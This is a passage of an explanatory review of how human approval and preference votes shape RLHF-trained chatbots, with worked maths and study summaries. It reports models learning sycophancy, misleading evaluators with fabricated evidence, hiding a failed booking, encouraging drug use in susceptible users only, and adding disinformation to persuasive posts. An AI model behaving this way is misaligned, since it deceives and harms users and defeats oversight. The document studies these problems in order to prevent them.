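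The same person may also vote differently at different times. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could shift what paid raters prefer. Suppose rested raters choose the more soothing of two answers 50% of the time and exhausted raters choose it 70% of the time. If each group casts half the votes, the soothing answer gets 60% of them, and the reward model learns to score soothing answers higher, even if more votes are collected under the same conditions.

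Nobody has yet measured such an effect in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not those who compare chatbot answers. A test would need records of how long raters had worked and what they had seen, which public datasets rarely include.

### Checking the data before training

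Researchers who know what a dataset rewards may be able to predict what a model will learn from it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this on Dolci, an open collection of preference pairs. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but applied it to a language model's internal activity instead of to embeddings. They listed the features that distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones, then trained the model on the pairs and measured how its behaviour changed.

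The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes for features measured across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. The researchers correctly predicted that the model would comply with more harmful requests. They also found a small group of pairs that rewarded sycophancy about physics, and after training the model was more likely to go along with users' speculative theories.

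Preventing these changes was harder than predicting them. One method subtracts an unwanted feature from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × strength of the feature

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This worked fairly well for restoring refusals of harmful requests. For physics sycophancy, even the best method produced no statistically reliable improvement. General sycophancy was already high before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found, and increasing λ hardly reduced it. Dolci is a general training collection, so these results are better evidence about the method than about what human voters like.

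Voters could also correct a model's interpretation of their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people chose between films or between actions in moral dilemmas, then saw plain-language guesses about their preferences and could edit them. The edits made predictions of their later choices more accurate. This approach may work less well for chatbot answers, because the traits the method found captured only 6% of the variation among them, compared with 14% to 17% for films, wines and dilemmas.

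### Do votes reward good answers?

Much of what voters reward is real help, so a model trained on their votes would learn a good deal about being useful. With length held constant, practical suggestions gained 36 points in Community Alignment and informative answers gained 44 in PRISM. Voters outside Arena mostly rejected harmful assistance. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that did not validate invalid moral claims, and in HH-RLHF truthfulness made an answer more likely to be chosen.

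As on forums, however, voters can reward correctness only when they can check it, so a wrong answer may win because it is clear and sounds confident. None of these studies measures how often this happens, partly because the largest analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers.

Expert voters should catch more of these errors. Studies of teaching evaluations support this indirectly, since ratings in Milan agreed better with teachers' effectiveness in classes with many able students. But experts have their own tastes, such as the medical experts' liking for jargon, and an answer that satisfies a cardiologist may confuse a patient. Expertise helps less on personal questions, because even an experienced counsellor who reads a conversation about a quarrel knows only one side of it.

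## How does training turn a slight bias in votes into a strong habit?

Voters favour agreeable answers only slightly. In HH-RLHF and Arena, the more agreeable of two answers won about 59% of the time, and often it was the better answer. A chatbot that matched this preference would be a little too agreeable. But training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so a small lead in score can greatly change how often the model gives an answer. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens.

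### From votes to a reward gap

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. The model can agree, which is wrong, or correct them. What matters is how people vote on mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of

log(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

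or about 0.5.

Real answers vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues average these log odds over all mixed pairs. They prove that if the votes fit the formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the votes don't fit the formula, a small average can have the opposite sign from that difference.

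The overall win rate doesn't determine the gap in mean reward, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 70% of their contests, but the other 10% win only one in 10,000. Agreeing answers then win 63% of contests overall, but their mean reward is 0.16 lower than that of correcting answers.

Raters may favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as on Arena, but they haven't tested this.

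### From a reward gap to a habit

RLHF maximises average reward minus a cost for moving away from the base policy. The ideal solution gives each answer y the probability

new(y) = base(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is its reward, β is the optimisation pressure and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's probability therefore grows exponentially with its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

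For any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, it follows that

change in how often it occurs = covariance(behaviour, e^(β × r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's answers. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to get larger weights. If each answer either agrees or corrects, this becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

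where p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ is the average weight e^(β × r) of agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of correcting ones. Under weak pressure, the change is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the gap in mean reward, so the sign of the gap determines the direction.

Suppose the base policy agrees about muscle and fat 30% of the time, every agreeing answer gets a reward of 0.5 and every correcting answer gets 0. With β = 4, m₁ is e², or 7.39, and m₀ is 1. The odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the model now agrees 76% of the time. The table shows the effect of other values of β and of a base policy that rarely agrees.

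| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 96% | 36% |

The raters' preference is 62% in every row. A model that starts at 50% matches the votes at β = 1, agreeing 62% of the time, while one that starts at 30% needs a β of about 2.7 to reach that level. Higher values of β exaggerate the majority's preference until the minority's has almost no effect. The last column shows that a model with firm knowledge is much harder to shift, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

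### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also apply pressure without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the best of four will correct the user only when all four answers do. The chance of agreement is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

which happens to be the same 76%. Here only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5.

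That example is extreme because some corrections usually outscore some agreeing answers. If rewards in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages still differ by 0.5, the best of four answers agrees only 41% of the time. Training with β = 4 would still raise agreement to 76%, because equal spread in the two groups raises m₁ and m₀ by the same factor.

Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and with β = 1 it rises from 30% to 49%. With β = 4 it falls to about 1%, because most of the probability goes to the rare excellent corrections. A developer who checks only average rewards could therefore predict the wrong direction.

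### What reward models favour in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

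They then had a different language model answer the same questions and kept the answer with the highest reward. Generating more answers to choose from made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common where it favoured correction. This is nearly guaranteed mathematically, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It is still useful to know that a gap measured on one language model's answers predicted how sycophancy would change in another's.

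The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but this is only one comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, interprets the work as showing that whether RLHF increases or decreases sycophancy depends on bias in the votes. That seems right, since the reward models favoured correction on most questions. It also fits the finding of Yang, Zehr and colleagues that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

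The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the style of the responses, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone, so the reward models may partly have preferred an encouraging tone. One prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that isn't really a mistake. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

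The effect of a full training run can be far smaller than in the muscle example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps, using an AI judge instead of human votes. The judge's grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down, even though the researchers had selected values likely to cause it. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

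### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, the simplest correction is to subtract something from the score of every answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the muscle example it is (1/4) × log(e²) = 0.5, exactly the size of the gap. Agreeing and correcting answers then have the same reward, and agreement stays at 30%. Of all policies that don't agree more than the base policy, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. It doesn't remove the 30% that was there to begin with.

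The penalty requires reliable detection of agreement. It also requires a way to tell when the user is wrong, because otherwise it would punish the model for agreeing with people who are right. Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers. Those answers keep their lead of 0.5, and with β = 4 agreement rises to 49% instead of staying at 30%. About two thirds of the agreeing answers would then be ones the detector misses, such as those that accept a false premise without saying so.

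Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward made several open models less sycophantic. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues found that the method worked less well on physics sycophancy.

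### When scores rise and quality falls

The explanation so far assumes that the reward model copies the raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models also make mistakes, and optimisation favours the answers they overrate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, the score it gave them kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

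When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The number a measures the initial benefit and b measures how quickly errors overtake it. The gain peaks at d = a / (2b), and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

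Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Adding a KL penalty to the reward acted much like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the base policy. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too.

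Later work calculates how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings little real benefit and risks making answers worse. More data raises the limit very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

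Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. It fitted well, even when simulated noise made a third of the labels wrong, though with noisy labels a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They haven't yet tested it with human votes or a fully trained policy.

Training on more comparisons reduces over-optimisation but, as with review scores, it can't remove a bias that the raters share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this kind of error, because it defines the gold model's scores as correct.

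### Persuading people without being right

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether training can raise approval without improving the work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used programming problems and questions about long stories. People had ten minutes to judge a program and three minutes to judge an answer about a story, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

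| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of such answers | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed the few tests that people wrote to check them.

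These results probably overstate the problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the original code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward model none of the story. Training under these conditions can't teach a model much about answering correctly, though it can still teach it to sound correct. When they repeated the training, their model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

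They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with the reward model based on general human preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. They repeated only one of the three experiments and not the human study. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, which was a less serious fault.

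Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, they argue that cutting long texts is common and that hiding the story imitates judges who have no time to read it. They had also found that training on true correctness improved correctness, so the cuts can't have made learning impossible everywhere. Their experiment is reasonable evidence about what happens when judges can't check an answer, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF misleads people whenever a task is difficult.

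*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test about shopping advice, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

### When approval training improves answers

The same mathematics applies to good qualities, such as correctness, as well as to sycophancy. If raters prefer correct answers 62% of the time and the base policy is correct 30% of the time, the same calculation with β = 4 makes it correct 76% of the time. Training can therefore also turn a slight preference for good answers into a strong habit, provided that the base policy sometimes produces them.

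When a user is wrong, raters may prefer an answer for being accurate or for agreeing with the user, and the outcome of training depends on how well they can check the answer. Suppose the model initially agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and agreement adds 0.3 to an answer's reward however well raters can check it. If raters can easily see which answer is accurate, accuracy might add 0.8, and training with β = 4 would cut agreement to about 5%. If they can hardly tell, accuracy might add only 0.1, and the same training would raise agreement to 49%.

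Raters can sometimes check advice more easily after seeing its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers played by another language model, which also gave the ratings. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1 for true usefulness, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price.

When the simulated customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction while true usefulness fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models were 8K, when neither was. When customers rated the advice after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, training improved both satisfaction and usefulness, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was 8K. False promises no longer raised ratings, because the chatbot couldn't change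 what the customer would discover.

An online study with real participants also found that the chatbots trained on delayed ratings were more useful and satisfying. But a simulation can immediately show whether a purchase meets a stated requirement. The outcome of advice about a quarrel or a career is much harder to simulate, because it may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

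## What happened when models were trained to please their users?

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and within days it had to withdraw the new version. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, which makes this the largest known case of approval training going wrong. The effect of the clicks is hard to isolate, though, because other things changed too.

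### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

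OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can do this without changing the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

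0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Training then favors that answer and can turn a small lead into a strong habit. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights.

The thumbs data are a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI didn't show that they were the main one. It called its explanation an early assessment and noted that memory had also made sycophancy worse in some cases. Separating the causes would require retraining the model with one change removed at a time, and OpenAI reports no such test. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

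The problem got through testing partly because the tests relied on similar signals. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The company's other evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones required before launch measured sycophancy.

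Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have similar misgivings about updates that turn out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

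### Learning whom to please

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of user feedback, but they lose some realism. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new version.

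They chose four situations in which they expected trouble.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A booking tool fails without the user seeing it | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
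| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model was already safety-trained and behaved well at first, apart from some of its advice to unsure users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, developed similar problems.

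The researchers partly built in this result by designing users who rewarded bad behaviour. In the more informative experiment, they made only a few users in the therapy-style chats susceptible to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to give it to those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

The model's ability to tell users apart explains why such a small minority mattered. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. A model that can't distinguish them would average

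0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.96

by encouraging everyone, so it would learn not to. A model that can distinguish them gains from the 2% and loses nothing with the rest. In the main experiment, the background information about susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers left this out. Memory and other forms of personalisation could supply similar clues in a real product. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them.

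Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often hardly moved even when every user was susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. A benchmark is unlikely to contain the particular clues that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mixture, did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which is harder to catch.

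When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read this reasoning might find it reassuring, but written reasoning is weak evidence about whether the model was deliberately manipulating anyone.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers call the setting with unsure users unrealistic. They did not measure whether a few percent of users reward harmful validation, though that is plausible. Llama-3-8B is also far less capable than the models of late 2026. A better model might retain more of its safety training, or it might be better at spotting susceptible users.

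### Rewarding replies and joy

Developers can also infer approval from behaviour that users never meant as feedback. An early study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), used conversations with BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta had put online in 2022. The researchers recorded how users responded to 3.1 million of the bot's messages and trained classifiers to predict different kinds of response. For every new message, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired response.

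The second column below shows how often crowdworkers preferred the chosen message to the original bot's, minus how often they preferred the original.

| Response the classifier aimed for | Lead with crowdworkers (points) | Controversial messages | Unfriendly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
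| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Aiming for any reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because people find it hard to leave a provocation unanswered. Aiming for joy halved the share to 8.5%. The figures are all multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 messages per condition. With samples of that size, the rise could just about be chance, but the fall probably isn't.

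Crowdworkers clearly preferred the messages chosen to draw long replies, even though these were unfriendly more often than the original bot's. Their preferences alone would not have revealed this side effect.

Joy looks like the better signal here, but Pang and colleagues didn't measure flattery or agreement. A model that told users what they wanted to hear would presumably get plenty of joyful replies. The researchers warn that avoiding controversy may prevent people from discussing serious matters, such as social injustice. They used these signals only to choose among ready-made messages, and training the bot on them could have stronger effects.

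### Winning an audience

Approval can also come from an audience that compares rival messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each real product description, candidate biography or news article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training then reinforced the message most of them preferred. A second method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

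A separate AI checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
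| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model said a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll in a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became slightly more popular.

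Some of the increases are tiny in absolute terms. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation is a difference of about four pitches across 1,024 products, and its pitches hardly became more persuasive. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts before training to 49 after, is much better evidence. The paper's headline figures also need care, because for elections the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

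The gains in approval carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 55.9% of comparisons, and real participants preferred them in 520 of 925, or 56.2%. Participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy, and a false detail can make a description more persuasive as long as nobody checks it.

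### How much does a "thank you" tell a model?

Users express approval and disapproval in words as well as clicks, but thanks and complaints are not equally informative. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and users thank it for 10% of the correct answers and 8% of the wrong ones, because many wrong answers are pleasant and plausible. A thank-you then raises the chance that an answer was correct only from 80% to 83%. Now suppose users explain what is wrong with 10% of the wrong answers and mistakenly object to 1% of the correct ones. Such a complaint lowers the chance that the answer was correct from 80% to 29%.

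The complaint also identifies the error. If an answer contains 20 statements and one is false, "the date is wrong" shows which one. "Thanks" doesn't establish that all 20 are true, since the user may not have checked any of them.

Praise can reward the wrong behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied logs from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in return for their conversations, and from the website now called Arena. Praise was rare in both. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for not refusing improper requests.

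Requests that earned praise were the best written and most specific on WildChat, but the worst on Arena. The WildChat result may mean that people were thanking the model for good work on hard tasks. On Arena, many of the praised requests came from users trying to get around a model's safety training, who praised it to encourage it to go further. A developer who pooled the two sources and rewarded every response that drew a "great job" would be training on praise of this kind as well as on thanks for good work.

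Praise can still be an excellent signal when the user knows the right answer and can see what the model did. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game with a model that could read images. The player and the model both saw ten abstract shapes, and the player described three to five for the model to select. After each round of games, the original version of the model read the conversations and judged whether the player had reacted well to each move. Over six rounds of play and retraining, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%.

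The most successful version was trained only on moves that received a positive response. This worked because the person knew which shapes were correct and saw each selection, so "good" nearly always meant the move was right. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually knows less about what the right answer is.

### Do complaints make models better?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback from chat logs improves a model, and the results were discouraging. They first trained two small models, Mistral and Vicuna, to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. Mistral improved on a test of short questions, but Vicuna hardly changed on that test and got worse on WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests.

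They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either after reading the complaint or from scratch, and trained the small models on the rewrites. On the short questions, using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, using them led to lower scores in all four, in one case 32 instead of 52.

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that a complaint often reveals a wish the user hadn't stated. A model that learns to guess at such wishes may follow clear instructions less closely, and WildBench consists largely of clear instructions. Some of the noise may also have come from the software that looked for feedback, which correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations.

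Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in September 2026. As described earlier, complaints helped models repair their answers. They also varied how much the complaint revealed about the errors they had planted in technical answers. The table shows how often each model fixed the error.

| What the model learned from the user | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
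| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row conveys roughly what a thumbs-down does. It helped, but a full explanation helped the small model about three times as much. The researchers left out praise because it doesn't point to a problem to repair, so their results can't show that praise is useless for training. Chen's game suggests that it is sometimes useful.

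AI judges also missed repairs in real conversations, as they did with planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which only the revision that used the complaint had solved the problem. A strong AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The remaining cases include ties as well as choices of the worse answer. Both percentages are approximate, like the earlier figures from real conversations.

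The planted errors are firmer evidence and suggest why judges fail. When the large model was the judge, it chose the correct answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with a complaint. A model that fails to detect an error in its own answer is also more likely to miss it in another answer. Revisions made with a complaint changed more of the substance, while those made without one more often changed the style, and the judge seemed to favour style.

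This may explain part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who used AI models to score their results. A reward model given only the original request rated the rewrite based on the complaint higher in 19% of direct comparisons. When it was also given the complaint, that rose to 48%. This explains the poor results on WildBench less easily, because those scores came from new questions that nobody had complained about, so there was no repair for the judge to miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only whether a model can revise an answer after reading a complaint. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't shown it.

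A fair complaint may not apply to other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the first answer wasn't wrong. An AI classified only 48% of the real complaints as containing something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest could help a chatbot serve the person who complained, but training on them would impose that person's wishes on everybody.

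### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Sycophancy persisted after the GPT-4o episode. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) measured how far models side with a user who is making a decision. Every model gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and on average all of them agreed with and flattered participants. The first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but this could easily be chance.

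Chatbots based on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were more sycophantic than about 65% of the models in the comparison. But the effects on users may be smaller than these findings suggest, because even chatbots that the researchers deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices. In the experiments on quarrels described earlier, by contrast, an endorsing reply made people less willing to apologise. One possible reason is that those experiments compared endorsement with criticism, a much larger contrast than that between an ordinary chatbot and a more flattering one.

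Developers' own tests give a somewhat better picture. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, although "wet blanket" responses had become slightly more common. A model can overcorrect for sycophancy by dismissing good ideas, which is no more accurate than praising bad ones.

Sycophancy doesn't fall steadily from one release to the next. The blog post *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's April tests, Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and noticeably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found that it was prone to giving in when users pushed back. The score comes from Petri, an automated audit that rates behaviour from 1 to 10 by combining how often a fault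 occurs with how serious it is. A model can therefore flatter users often but mildly and still get a low score, whereas a count of supportive and critical points would pick up that flattery. This may be why the audits and the July study give such different impressions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. These instructions come from whoever sets up the chatbot, not from its users, so this isn't sycophancy in the usual sense, but like sycophancy, it puts compliance ahead of accuracy.

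Developers still use human approval. Anthropic says in its September card that it pays crowdworkers to choose between answers, among other tasks. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

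## How can merit be separated from popularity in approval data?

Earlier sections described fixes for specific problems, such as pairing papers of similar age and field, reversing votes against refusals, or penalising agreement with false beliefs. More general methods each target one source of undeserved approval: exposure, group loyalty, common opinion or momentary pleasure. They all need more information than a count of approvals contains.

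### Correcting for who saw what

The surest way to stop visibility from affecting votes is to choose at random who sees each item. If a site shows items A and B to 1,000 random visitors each, the two audiences will be alike and the items' approval counts will be comparable. But this requires showing many people items that turn out to be poor, so most approval data come from ordinary rankings.

Inverse-probability weighting tries to correct such data afterwards, by dividing each approval by the chance that a visitor saw the item. Suppose the site in the first section's example had 20,000 visitors. Half of them saw item A, which got 100 approvals, and 500 saw item B, which got 40. The weighted totals are

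A: 100 / 0.5 = 200

B: 40 / 0.025 = 1,600

so B now wins the pair. These totals estimate how many approvals each item would have received if everyone had seen it. The method works because the chance of being seen cancels out:

P(seen) × P(approves if seen) / P(seen) = P(approves if seen)

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied this idea to clicks on search results, which depend heavily on a result's position. The calculation uses only clicked results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains that a missing click may mean the user rejected the result or never looked at it.

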